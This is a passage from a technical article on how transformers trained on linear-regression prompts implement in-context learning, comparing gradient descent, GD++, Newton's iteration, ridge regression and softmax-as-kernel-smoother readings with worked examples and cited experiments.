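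On linear regression, though, this description covers every method in the table, so we can't use it to tell whether the model fitted anything. The weights are also no longer similarity scores. Finding them means solving the equations of kernel ridge regression, or approaching the solution step by step, which is the fitting that the retrieval description was supposed to avoid.

A defender of the retrieval view might instead let the measure of similarity change with depth. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, describes attention as a learned kernel smoother whose kernel depends on the layer and on the sequence. An early layer may build a feature, and a later one may compare tokens by it. Zhao also warns against reading too much into the word "kernel". A classical kernel is a fixed function of two inputs, whereas attention scores come from hidden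 states that have already mixed information from the whole preceding sequence. If the kernel can vary this much, one can describe almost any calculation as a look-up.

Von Oswald and colleagues say a deep transformer approaches a method that solves for its coefficients, which is a form of kernel regression in the broad sense. The objection therefore rules out only smoothing in the strict sense, not kernel regression as a whole.

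### Other ways to reach the least-squares answer

For every method in the table, the label weight on example $i$ has the form $x_i \cdot M x$, where $M$ is a square matrix. The prediction is

$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(x_i \cdot M x)$$

With $S = X^\top X$, one gradient step gives $M = \frac{\eta}{n} I$, two steps give $M = \frac{\eta}{n}\big(2I - \frac{\eta}{n} S\big)$, ridge regression gives $M = (S + \lambda I)^{-1}$, and least squares gives $M = S^{-1}$ when the inverse exists. As in a single layer, $M$ can be treated as part of the similarity measure or part of the fitting. Under either description, the hard part is obtaining an $M$ close to the inverse.

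Plain gradient descent is slow at this when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. The usual measure of this imbalance is the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest factor by which $S$ stretches a vector. In the two-example problem it is about 6.9, because the two inputs point in similar directions. Each step with $\eta = 1$ removes only 19% of the remaining error in the weaker direction. A larger learning rate would remove more, but one that is too large makes the error in the stronger direction grow.

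**Preconditioned gradient descent**, which a single layer can already carry out, replaces the learning rate with a matrix $A$:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - A\,\nabla L(w)$$

where $\nabla L(w)$ is the gradient of the loss. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, showed that a stack of linear attention layers carries out exactly these updates if each layer's value matrix keeps only the label and its key-query product acts only on the inputs. That product supplies $A$, and each layer can have a different one.

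They also worked out the best $A$ for a single layer. Suppose that the inputs are Gaussian with variance $\lambda_i$ along direction $i$, and that the true weights have variance 1 in every direction. The best step size along direction $i$ is then

$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

In long prompts, the step size approaches $1/\lambda_i$, which cancels the difference in variance between the directions. In short prompts, the second term makes the step smaller. If the variances are 1 and 0.01, the step sizes are about 0.9 and 16 with 20 context examples, compared with 1 and 100 with unlimited examples. A short prompt provides little information about the low-variance direction, and a smaller step keeps the prediction from depending too heavily on it.

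Their theorem for several layers is weaker. It shows that when the true weights vary in inverse proportion to the inputs, the training loss has essentially zero gradient at certain settings where every layer uses a multiple of the inverse input covariance. It does not establish that these settings minimize the loss.

The preconditioner $A$ is part of the transformer's trained weights, so it can fit the average prompt but not adapt to each one. If the training inputs vary equally in all directions, the best single-layer $A$ is just a learning rate, $n/(n+d+1)$ for inputs with $d$ entries. This learning rate doesn't adjust for two examples in a prompt that happen to lie close together.

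The learned matrix can rotate the gradient as well as rescale it. In the master's thesis *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) reduced the forward pass of linear transformers that reuse the same weights in every layer to preconditioned gradient descent. With two layers and two-dimensional inputs, the best preconditioner only stretches the gradient when there are fewer than 15 context examples. With 15 or more, it also has a skew-symmetric part, which rotates the gradient, so the implicit model no longer moves in the direction of steepest descent, even after rescaling.

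**GD++** gets around the fixed matrix by changing the inputs. Von Oswald and colleagues introduced it as a variant of gradient descent in which each layer takes a gradient step on the labels and at the same time transforms every input:

$$x_j \;\longrightarrow\; x_j - \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i \cdot x_j)\, x_i \;=\; (I - \gamma S)\, x_j$$

The transformation is a form of linear attention. The layer compares each input with all the context inputs and subtracts a little of what that input has in common with them. In the construction, the value matrix passes on the input as well as the error, and the projection matrix multiplies the input part by $-\gamma$. $\gamma$ is fixed after training, but $S$ comes from the prompt, so the effect adapts to the prompt's examples.

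With $\gamma = 0.2$, the two inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ become $(0.6, -0.2)$ and $(0.4, 0.6)$. The angle between them grows from 45 to about 75 degrees, and the condition number falls from 6.9 to about 1.8. The second gradient step then reduces the loss more. If each method uses its best learning rate for that step, plain gradient descent lowers the loss from 0.31 to 0.0625, while GD++ lowers it to about 0.016.

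In terms of the original inputs, GD++ preconditions its second step with $(I - \gamma S)^2$. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that the calculation resembles the first few terms of a Neumann series, which builds the inverse of a matrix from its powers. So GD++ already partly inverts $S$ for each prompt.

**Newton's iteration** for matrix inversion sets out to do that and nothing else. (Newton's method for minimising a loss is a different procedure, which needs the inverse as an ingredient.) It starts from a rough guess $M_0$ and repeats

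$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k$$

The one-dimensional case shows why this works. To find the reciprocal of 4 without dividing, start from $m = 0.1$ and repeatedly replace $m$ by $2m - 4m^2$. The results are 0.16, 0.218, 0.246 and 0.2499. The relative error starts at 0.6 and each round squares it. Matrices behave in the same way, because

$$I - M_{k+1} S = (I - M_k S)^2$$

By this identity, $k$ rounds starting from $M_0 = \frac{\eta}{n} I$, which corresponds to one gradient step, give exactly the same weights as $2^k$ gradient steps. In the two-example problem, the prediction starts at 0.5 and becomes 0, −0.31, −0.70, −0.95 and −0.998 over five rounds, which are equivalent to 32 gradient steps.

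Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, start Newton's iteration from a multiple of $S$ instead, but find a similar gap between it and gradient descent. The number of gradient steps needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the condition number, while the number of Newton rounds grows only with its logarithm. Doubling the condition number therefore doubles the number of gradient steps but adds only a round or two of Newton's iteration. Fu and colleagues prove that a transformer can carry out $k$ rounds in $k$ layers, plus a constant number of layers for preparation and read-out. An earlier construction took 13 layers per round. Giannou and colleagues show that even linear attention alone can perform one round in two layers.

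The hidden vectors need only a small multiple of $d$ entries, which may seem too few, since $M$ has $d^2$. But no token has to store $M$. It is enough for token $j$ to hold $x_j$ and the product $M x_j$, because a Newton round changes that product by

$$M x_j \;\longrightarrow\; 2 M x_j - \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i \cdot M x_j)\, M x_i$$

The sum is linear attention, with $M x_j$ as the query, $x_i$ as the key and $M x_i$ as the value. After the last round, a final layer compares the test token's $M x$ with each $x_i$ and adds up the labels, weighted by these comparisons. A transformer built like this would compute an almost exact least-squares prediction without ever representing the fitted weights. Only the final layer uses the labels, and it does so as a look-up. One could fairly call this a learning algorithm, given what it computes, but it doesn't match the usual picture of an implicit model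 that improves from layer to layer.

Fu and colleagues treat Newton's iteration as an alternative to gradient descent. The distinction holds for plain gradient descent but is less clear for its variants. Fu and colleagues themselves note that Vladymyrov and colleagues (2024) later found that a version of gradient descent can imitate Newton's iteration by implicitly approximating the inverse.

**Sherman–Morrison updates** reach the ridge solution exactly, by taking in one example at a time. The construction comes from *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* and rests on a formula from 1950 for correcting an inverse after a small change to the matrix. The matrix that ridge regression has to invert is $\lambda I$ plus one term $x_i x_i^\top$ for each example. The inverse of $\lambda I$ is simply $I/\lambda$. If $B$ is the inverse before an example arrives, then afterwards it is

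$$B - \frac{(B x_i)(B x_i)^\top}{1 + x_i \cdot B x_i}$$

In the two-example problem with a penalty of 1, $B$ starts as the identity. The two updates give

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & -0.2 \\ -0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the last matrix by $(4, 3)$, the sum of each input times its label, gives the ridge weights $(1, 1)$. With these weights, the prediction for the test input is 0.

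To turn this into a transformer, the paper shows that a single standard layer can do any one of four operations: copy entries from one token to another, multiply two small matrices held in a token, divide by an entry, or apply a fixed linear map. A chain of these layers then performs one update. The number of layers doesn't depend on the problem size, but each token must hold the whole matrix $B$, which takes 400 numbers for 20-dimensional inputs. The paper's construction for a gradient step only needs space proportional to the input dimension.

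The main drawback of Sherman–Morrison is that each example needs its own group of layers, because its update starts from the previous result. Newton's iteration handles all the examples together, and the number of layers it needs depends on the accuracy required. The models in the same paper had at most 16 layers and read prompts of 40 examples, so the Sherman–Morrison construction would not fit in them as written.

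All these constructions prove only that suitable weights exist. Which of the algorithms a transformer comes to match after training is an empirical matter.

### Why ridge regression is the Bayesian answer

With the right penalty, ridge regression has the lowest expected error of any method when the noise and the true weights are Gaussian and centred on zero. The reason has nothing to do with steps or layers. Let the weights have variance $\tau^2$ in each direction and the noise variance $\sigma^2$. After seeing the examples, Bayes' rule gives every candidate $w$ a probability density proportional to

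$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2\Big)\;\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\lVert w \rVert^2\Big)$$

The first factor measures how well $w$ explains the labels, and the second how plausible it was beforehand. The product is largest where the total exponent is closest to zero. Multiplying that exponent by $-2\sigma^2$ turns it into

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

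which is the ridge objective with $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$. So the ridge solution is the most probable $w$. It is also the average of all candidates weighted by their probability, called the posterior mean, because the exponent is quadratic in $w$ and the density is therefore another Gaussian, whose peak and mean coincide.

The mean matters because predictions are scored by squared error, and the guess with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible answers. The average of $w \cdot x$ over the posterior is the posterior mean times $x$, which is the ridge prediction. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* gives this derivation to explain why a transformer trained on such prompts should end up close to ridge regression. The argument uses only the training data and the loss, so it would hold equally for a model with no attention layers and no implicit gradient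 descent.

The penalty of 1 in the example corresponds to noise as large as the spread of the weights. Noisier labels require a larger penalty, which shrinks the fitted weights. As the noise goes to zero, so does the penalty, and the prediction approaches the least-squares prediction, using the shortest $w$ if several fit equally well.

Multiplied by $\sigma^2$, each Sherman–Morrison matrix is the remaining uncertainty about $w$. The first example, $(1, 0)$, halves the uncertainty about the first weight and leaves the second unchanged, since that input contains no information about it. After the second example, $(1, 1)$, the matrix has negative off-diagonal entries because this example reveals the sum of the two weights more precisely than either weight alone, so if one is higher than estimated, the other is probably lower.

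The equivalence depends on knowing both variances in advance. If the noise level differs from prompt to prompt, the best predictor has to infer it from the labels, and it averages several ridge solutions with weights that depend on how well each noise level explains those labels. Zhao makes a similar point about prompts that may come from several families of tasks. While the examples fit more than one family, the best prediction is a weighted compromise between them. In both cases the weights applied to the labels depend on the labels themselves, so doubling every label need not double the prediction, and even the weaker retrieval description fails.

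## Which algorithm do transformers trained on regression problems come to use?

The algorithm depends mostly on the transformer's depth. A single layer of linear attention learns to take one step of gradient descent, as both experiments and theorems show. Deeper transformers come close to least squares, or to ridge regression if the labels are noisy, and they need far fewer layers than plain gradient descent would need steps. Researchers disagree about whether this makes them a variant of gradient descent. A model trained on only a small set of tasks may not fit the examples at all, because it can identify which of those tasks produced them.

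### The first experiments

Garg and colleagues' regression-trained transformer had 12 layers of softmax attention and 9.5 million weights. They compared it with least squares and with two cruder methods, one that averages the labels of the nearest examples and one that uses the average of $y_i x_i$ as the weight vector. They scaled the squared error so that always predicting zero scores 1. The transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 context examples, which matches the number of input dimensions, and 0.0006 with 40. Least squares had no error with 20 or more examples because the labels had no noise. Both cruder methods did far worse than the transformer.

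One gradient step from zero with a learning rate of 1 produces the average of $y_i x_i$. Even with the best learning rate, $n/(n+d+1)$, one step would leave an error of about 0.34 after 40 examples, more than 500 times the transformer's. So the 12-layer model isn't doing what a single linear layer does, and it isn't averaging neighbours either. Memorising weight vectors from training couldn't explain its accuracy, because picking the best of the 32 million used in training for each test prompt would still give an error of about 0.2.

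Garg and colleagues then changed the prompts without retraining the model. In one test, each input coordinate had the same sign in every context example, so the examples all lay in one corner of the space and the test input usually lay in another. This makes nearest-neighbour averaging much less accurate. The transformer's error rose to 0.004 with 40 examples, still close to least squares. In another test, the inputs came from a random 10-dimensional subspace, so any examples after the tenth were redundant. The error was 0.0014 with 20 examples, which suggests that the model accounts for similarities among the examples.

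The transformer only approximates least squares. Multiplying all the inputs by 3 makes no difference to least squares, but it raised the transformer's error to 0.58. Multiplying the true weights by 3 raised the error only to 0.028. The approximation is good over the range of inputs the model met in training and some way beyond.

In another experiment that bears on the retrieval description, they trained a model on problems in which only 3 of the 20 true coefficients were nonzero. With 10 examples, its error was 0.09, about the same as the 0.08 of Lasso, a regression method whose penalty favours solutions with many zeros. Least squares has an expected error of 0.5 here, and no method that sets its label weights from the inputs alone can do better on average. The expected error of such a method depends only on the variances and correlations of the true coefficients, which don't reveal that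 most of them are zero. The trained transformer's label weights must therefore depend on the labels, so even the weaker retrieval description (a weighted sum of labels, with weights fixed by the inputs) is false for this model.

### Does training find the gradient step?

Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training a single linear attention layer would produce the matrices they had written by hand. Their inputs had 10 entries, each drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1. Each prompt had a new weight vector and 10 noise-free context examples. They compared the trained layer with a control layer that used the hand-written matrices and a learning rate tuned on 10,000 tasks.

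On 10,000 validation tasks, they measured how far apart the two layers' predictions and sensitivities were. A sensitivity is the derivative of the prediction with respect to the test input. For a linear predictor, this derivative is the fitted weight vector, so comparing sensitivities compares the layers' implicit models. The two layers agreed almost perfectly on both measures in runs from five random seeds.

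Two layers can make similar predictions by different means, so they ran three further checks.

- They averaged the trained matrices with the hand-written ones. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually gives a bad network, but here the loss stayed the same. (They first corrected for scale, since a factor can move from the key-query product to the value product without changing the output.)
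- They tested both layers on inputs and true weights from outside the training range. Both got worse, and by the same amount. With larger inputs the learning rate is too high, so a gradient step overshoots, and the trained layer overshot too.
- They applied the trained layer over and over, although training had used it only once per prompt. After they damped each update by a factor of 0.75, the loss fell just as it did under repeated gradient steps.

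This is good evidence that training arrives at the construction. It can't distinguish the learning description from the retrieval description, since for one linear layer they are the same sum. Training also had little to determine. The input distribution stays the same if coordinates are swapped or change sign, so the best similarity matrix has to treat all coordinates alike, which makes it a multiple of the identity, with the learning rate as the multiple.

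### What the theorems establish

Three papers from 2023 put the one-layer result on a firm footing. Mahankali and colleagues and Ahn and colleagues worked out which layer has the lowest possible training loss, and Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, showed that training can reach it. All three assume a single head of linear attention, tokens that hold an input together with its label, Gaussian inputs centred on zero, true weights centred on zero, and an unlimited supply of training prompts. They differ in the details:

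| Paper | Inputs | True weights | Label noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahankali and colleagues | Equal variance in all directions | Equal variance in all directions | Yes | Every best layer takes one gradient step |
| Ahn and colleagues | Any covariance | Equal variance in all directions | No | A best layer takes one preconditioned step |
| Zhang and colleagues | Any covariance | Equal variance in all directions | No | Training from a suitable start reaches that layer |

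The proof by Mahankali and colleagues also explains why the layer learns to take a gradient step. They rewrite the training loss as a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's fitted weights and the ridge regression solution, so training moves the layer towards ridge regression. But ridge regression inverts a matrix that depends on the prompt, and one linear layer can only add and multiply entries of the prompt a fixed number of times. One gradient step is the closest it can get. On this account, the layer learns gradient descent only because it can't compute ridge regression, and a more capable model trained on the same loss should learn a different algorithm.

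Even when the training tasks are nonlinear, such as predicting labels produced by a random neural network, the best single layer still takes one gradient step on a linear regression loss, because it cannot use the nonlinear structure.

Zhang and colleagues give an exact formula for the trained layer's prediction, in which the learning rate depends on the length of the training prompts and is fixed after training. With 20-dimensional inputs of variance 1 and training prompts of 40 examples, the learning rate is 40/61, or about 0.66. If a test prompt has a million examples, the average of $y_i x_i$ will be almost exactly the true $w$, but the layer will still multiply it by 0.66 and predict about two thirds of the right answer. In their general bound, the error from short test prompts shrinks as $1/M$ for $M$ test examples, and the error from short training prompts shrinks as $1/N^2$ for training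 length $N$. Adding test examples cannot remove the error from short training prompts.

The layer handles noisy labels, unfamiliar true weights and unusual test inputs if the prompt is long. It fails when the context inputs have a different distribution from those in training. If all the context inputs double, the average of $y_i x_i$ quadruples, and so does the fitted weight vector. The layer remained brittle even when Zhang and colleagues trained it on prompts with varied input distributions. Larger softmax transformers handled such shifts better. This agrees with the results of Garg and colleagues, whose 12-layer model had an error of only 0.043 when the inputs doubled.

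The convergence theorem requires training to start with only one nonzero entry in the value product, the one that acts on the label, and with a key-query product that acts only on the inputs. The two products must also have the same overall size, which must not be too large. From there, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) reaches the best layer even though the loss is not convex. Zhang and colleagues chose this start because it keeps the two products in balance throughout training, and they leave other random starts for future work. In the experiments by von Oswald and colleagues, the layers started from small weights without this structure and still reached the construction, although when the loss suddenly dropped varied with the random seed.

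The assumption of unlimited prompts also matters in practice. *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (2023) proves a bound on the number of training tasks one linear layer needs, and compares the resulting error with that of optimally tuned ridge regression.

The three theorems all assume that the true weights average zero, which is also where the implicit model starts. Suppose instead that the true weight is always 3, and that the inputs are single numbers. A learner could then predict $3x$ without using the examples. A linear attention layer can't, because its output is always proportional to a quantity computed from the examples, here their average squared input, which varies by chance from prompt to prompt. With 10 Gaussian inputs, even the best such layer has an expected squared error of one sixth of the average squared label.

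Xie and colleagues found that an MLP can supply the missing baseline but extra attention heads cannot. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) proves that weights exist that make a deeper model take several preconditioned gradient descent steps from any starting point.

### Deeper models do better than gradient descent

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a model that applies the same linear attention layer twice. It did better than two steps of plain gradient descent, which it would have matched if each layer took one step. Early in training, its predictions were close to those of two plain gradient steps, but by the end they were much closer to those of GD++, the variant that also transforms the inputs at each layer. A single tuned value of $\gamma$ was enough for this match. A five-layer model with separate weights in each layer also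 matched GD++ when each GD++ step had its own learning rate and $\gamma$, ten numbers in all.

The evidence is weaker for five layers than for one. With five layers, averaging the trained weights with the constructed ones raised the loss, so the two models match in their predictions and sensitivities but not in their weights. Putting back the softmax and the usual normalisation between layers also made the agreement worse.

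Theory partly supports GD++. Ahn and colleagues proved that for two layers, with inputs of equal variance and matrices restricted to a simple symmetric form, two gradient steps with separate step sizes for each coordinate give the lowest loss. When they loosened the restriction so that layers could also change the inputs, they found that a generalised GD++ is a stationary point of the training loss, but they did not prove that it is the global minimum. In their experiments with three layers, training converged to weights of this form, with a loss close to zero.

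*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* took a different approach and looked for the textbook method whose answers come closest to those of a full softmax transformer. Its main model had 16 layers and read 40 context examples with 8-dimensional inputs. The candidates were:

- averages of the three nearest examples, with and without weighting by distance
- one gradient step on all the examples together
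- one pass of stochastic gradient descent, which takes a small step for each example in turn
- ridge regression with various penalties
- least squares

The paper compares two methods by the squared difference between their predictions and by the distance between their weight vectors. A transformer doesn't output a weight vector, so the paper fits a linear model to the transformer's predictions on many test inputs and uses that model's weights.

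Least squares was clearly the closest match to the transformer. The squared difference between their predictions was below 0.01 for almost any number of examples, while nearest neighbours matched especially poorly. With fewer than eight examples, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and the transformer's predictions matched those of the shortest one. When the labels were noisy, ridge regression matched the transformer better than least squares did, and at every noise level the best-matching penalty was the one given by Bayes' rule.

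These comparisons show what the model computes but little about how, because any procedure that reaches the best answer would pass them, including gradient descent with enough steps. Smaller models are more informative because they can't reach the best answer. On problems without noise, one-layer models came closest to a single step of gradient descent, though not very close. Models with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and models with eight or more came closest to least squares.

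The paper calls these shifts algorithmic phase transitions. A less dramatic explanation for the middle phase is that the model takes a handful of improved gradient steps, which could look like ridge regression even without a penalty. Stopping gradient descent early shrinks the fitted weights, most of all in directions where the inputs vary little, and a ridge penalty does nearly the same. The paper did not test this explanation, because its candidate algorithms did not include gradient descent with more than one step.

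### Looking for the fitted weights inside the model

The same paper also searched the model's activations for quantities that a learning algorithm would compute, using problems with four-dimensional inputs. It used probes, which are small networks trained to recover a given quantity from a frozen model's activations. The two targets were the moment vector $X^\top y$, which is the sum of each input times its label, and the least-squares weight vector.

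Probes recovered the moment vector and the weight vector from the deeper layers, but not from the input layer. The moment vector became readable around layer 7 and the weight vector around layer 12. As a control, the researchers trained another transformer on tasks whose weights never changed, so it didn't need to learn from the prompt. Probes did significantly worse at recovering the moment vector from that model.

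That is the most direct evidence for an implicit model in a regression-trained transformer, but it has limits. Two-layer probes worked better than linear ones, so the model stores these quantities in some nonlinear form, unlike the hand-built constructions. The order in which the quantities appear doesn't identify the algorithm. The moment vector is proportional to the result of the first gradient step from zero, but ridge regression, least squares and Newton's iteration also use it, multiplying it by a matrix. The probes also show only that the information is present. To know that the model relies on the stored weights, an experimenter would have to alter them and see the prediction change accordingly.

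### Gradient descent or Newton's iteration?

Fu and colleagues compared the methods one layer at a time. They used the same 12-layer architecture and training as Garg and colleagues, with 20-dimensional inputs and up to 40 examples. After training, they froze the transformer and fitted a new read-out to each layer to turn its activations into a prediction. For each layer, they then looked for the iteration of each candidate method whose errors were most similar to the layer's.

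From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer made about as much progress as three rounds of Newton's iteration. The number of gradient steps needed to match the layers grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. These two findings are nearly equivalent, because each Newton round has the same effect as doubling the gradient steps taken so far, so three rounds multiply them by eight. The data rule out a model in which each layer adds a fixed number of plain gradient steps.

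In a second experiment, Fu and colleagues drew inputs with a hundred times as much variance in half of the directions as in the other half, and chose new directions for each prompt. Gradient descent now took about 2,000 steps to converge, but the transformer's performance still closely matched that of Newton's iteration after 21 rounds, the same number as on ordinary inputs.

This test is informative because the directions are random and change with every prompt. A preconditioner fixed in training can't correct for them, so the model has to compute the correction from the examples. Methods that do this are usually called second-order, because they use the curvature of the loss (how fast the gradient changes) as well as the gradient. For linear regression, the matrix $S = X^\top X$ contains all the curvature.

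Fu and colleagues conclude that the model approximately implements "some second-order method", not necessarily Newton's iteration. Another second-order method, BFGS, which estimates the curvature from successive gradients, tracked the layers as steadily as Newton's iteration did. Conjugate gradient and limited-memory BFGS, which use less curvature information, converged more slowly than the transformer.

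The trained model can't be running their own construction either, because that needs $k + 8$ layers for $k$ rounds. A 12-layer transformer would manage four rounds, but the trained one reached the equivalent of about 21. Its middle layers compute more efficiently than any circuit researchers have written down for this purpose. The construction fits the model's width better than its depth. With 20-dimensional inputs, models with 32 or 64 entries per token matched least squares, while narrower ones failed.

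Fu and colleagues studied only deeper models, so their results do not conflict with those of von Oswald and colleagues for one layer. For several layers, both groups report that trained transformers beat plain gradient descent, so plain gradient descent with one step per layer does not describe the deep models well. GD++ also beats plain gradient descent, by using the curvature of the loss on the current prompt. In their multilayer experiments, von Oswald and colleagues mostly trained attention-only networks without a softmax, with two or five layers, while Fu and colleagues trained full transformers with 12. Fu and colleagues count the version of gradient descent that imitates Newton's iteration as support for their claim. Much of the remaining disagreement is over whether a method that transforms its inputs until gradient descent becomes fast should still count as gradient descent.

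The architecture also matters. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM on the same problems. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size. Its errors were much larger than the transformer's, and it fitted recent examples better than early ones. Online gradient descent, which makes one update per example and then discards it, behaves the same way. The transformer, which can access every example, showed no such bias.

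### Models that write their weights down

In the experiments so far, the model encodes the fitted weights in its activations, if at all. Newer work trains the model to output them, a task called in-context weight prediction. The prompt contains the examples and a slot for the current estimate of $w$. The model outputs an improved estimate, which fills the slot on the next pass. Feeding intermediate results back through the prompt, as in a language model's chain of thought, lets one layer carry out many steps.

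*Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) showed that a single linear attention layer learns to take repeated gradient steps through chain of thought. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) analyses the same type of layer, whose update is a linear transformation of the gradient on the examples. The second paper assumes that the layer's matrices have a simple block pattern, because earlier proofs showed that training produces this pattern from suitable starting weights.

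*Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026) found that such a layer can go beyond plain gradient steps. The heavy-ball method adds to each step a fraction $\beta$ of the previous one:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta\,\nabla L(w_k) + \beta\,(w_k - w_{k-1})$$

The extra term works like momentum, building up speed in directions where successive steps agree and damping movement in directions where they alternate. In the two-example problem from the earlier sections, plain gradient descent with its best learning rate leaves about 75% of the error after each step. Heavy ball with its best settings leaves about 45% per step in the long run.

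It is hard to dispute that these models are learning, because they output a weight vector that visibly improves. But the researchers designed the task to produce that vector, so the result doesn't show that a model trained only to predict labels represents one internally.

### Few tasks or many

All the theorems assume that each training prompt comes with new true weights. Garg and colleagues tested what happens when training prompts reuse a fixed set of weight vectors. With only 1,000 different vectors, their model still did some in-context learning on new tasks. With 10,000, its error was close to that of the model that had seen 32 million. Choosing the best of the 10,000 for each prompt would have given a larger error, about 0.5, so this model too had learned a general method.

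A model trained on a fixed set of tasks has an alternative to regression, which is to work out which of them it is facing. If the known weight vectors $w_1, \ldots, w_K$ are equally common and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the best estimate for the training tasks is

$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_{m} w_m \exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - w_m \cdot x_i)^2\big)}{\sum_{m} \exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - w_m \cdot x_i)^2\big)}$$

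This is a softmax average, and so a look-up, but it looks up tasks stored in the transformer's weights rather than context examples. Suppose the stored tasks have regression weights 1 and 3, the noise variance is 1, and the prompt contains the pairs (1, 5) and (2, 10), which both fit a weight of 5. The formula gives almost exactly 3, the stored weight nearer to 5, and more examples of the same kind won't change that. Ridge regression with a penalty of 1 gives about 4.2 and approaches 5 as examples are added.

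In 2023, Raventós and colleagues used this pair of predictors to study regression-trained transformers in *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*. They varied the number of training tasks and found a threshold below which the models behaved like the memorising formula and failed on new tasks. Above it, the models behaved like ridge regression. This is odd because the memorising formula would still have had the lower loss on the training tasks, so the models generalised by not reaching the best solution to the problem they were trained on.

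Wurgaft and colleagues offered an explanation in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025). They model a transformer's output as a weighted mixture of the two predictors, with weights that shift during training. A predictor gains weight if it fits the training data well and loses weight if it is complex, and a predictor must be more complex to memorise more tasks.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains rather than regression problems. A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next. The training sequences had up to 256 states and came from a fixed set of chains. The researchers cut connections in the models one at a time, measured the effect, and found separate circuits for memorising and generalising.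 The memorising circuit pools the sequence into a summary of which chain it comes from, then uses the summary to recall that chain's probabilities. The generalising circuit finds earlier occurrences of the current state in the sequence and averages what came after them.

Gibson and colleagues also found two thresholds in the number of chains instead of one. Below the first, the memorising circuit forms before the generalising one can. Between the two, the model generalises at first, then switches to memorising after a delay that grows steeply as the number of chains nears the second threshold. Above the second, the model keeps generalising, which they attribute to a limit on how many chains the memorising circuit can encode. If transformers trained on regression work similarly, the algorithm an experimenter finds could depend on when training stopped.

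The generalising circuit is also clearly a form of retrieval, since it averages over matching entries in the context. Such averaging is nearly optimal for Markov chains. In linear regression, models can do better by going beyond averaging, so fitting methods succeed there partly because of the choice of task.

### Examples that resemble each other

Nearly all of these studies draw the examples in a prompt independently, but neighbouring items in real sequences tend to be similar. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, worked out how this similarity affects linear attention and checked their predictions on more realistic transformers.

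If the context inputs are correlated with each other but not with the test input, the prompt behaves like a shorter one with independent examples. For $\ell$ examples and noise variance $\rho$, the effective length is

$$\ell_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1+\rho}{k_2+\rho}\,\ell, \qquad k_2 = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{a,b} K_{ab}^2$$

where $K_{ab}$ is the correlation between inputs $a$ and $b$. Independent inputs give $k_2 = 1$ and lose nothing. If every input appears twice, $k_2 = 2$, and without noise a prompt of 40 examples is worth 20. With a noise variance of 1 it is worth about 27, because the two copies carry different noise and averaging them still helps. The formula holds for large problems in which the correlations fade over a distance much shorter than the prompt. With longer-lasting correlations, adding examples may hardly add information, and the theory can break down.

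When the test input is also correlated with the context, the error falls because some of the examples are close to that input. In experiments by Letey and colleagues, linear attention gained only modestly from this, while softmax attention gained much more. They attribute the larger gain to softmax attention's ability to give the most informative examples the largest weights.

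## Does the softmax in real attention favour the kernel reading?

Softmax favours the kernel reading for a single attention head. Softmax attention has exactly the form of the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, so one head can only return a weighted average of the labels. Most of this support for the kernel reading disappears in larger models, because two heads can subtract one average from another to approximate a gradient step, and a deep softmax transformer can fit a model in the kernel's feature space.

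### One softmax head is a smoother

Suppose that the queries and keys are the inputs themselves, the values are the labels, and the layer leaves out the usual scaling of the scores. Softmax attention then predicts

$$\hat{y}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \exp(x \cdot x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(x \cdot x_j)}$$

which is the Nadaraya-Watson estimator with the kernel $K(x, x_i) = \exp(x \cdot x_i)$.

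In the two-example problem, this smoother gives the labels 1 and 3 weights of 0.73 and 0.27 and predicts 1.54, although the true value is −1. Rescaling the scores wouldn't help much, because the prediction always stays between 1 and 3. Large scores move it towards 1, scores near zero move it towards 2, and reversing their sign moves it towards 3. *A Coulomb Particle Model for Learning Kernel Attention in Transformers* (2026) attributes this limit to the denominator, which forces the output to be a convex combination (an average whose weights are nonnegative and sum to one). The value matrix can multiply the average by a constant, but training fixes the same constant for every prompt.

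The exponential kernel is closely related to the Gaussian one:

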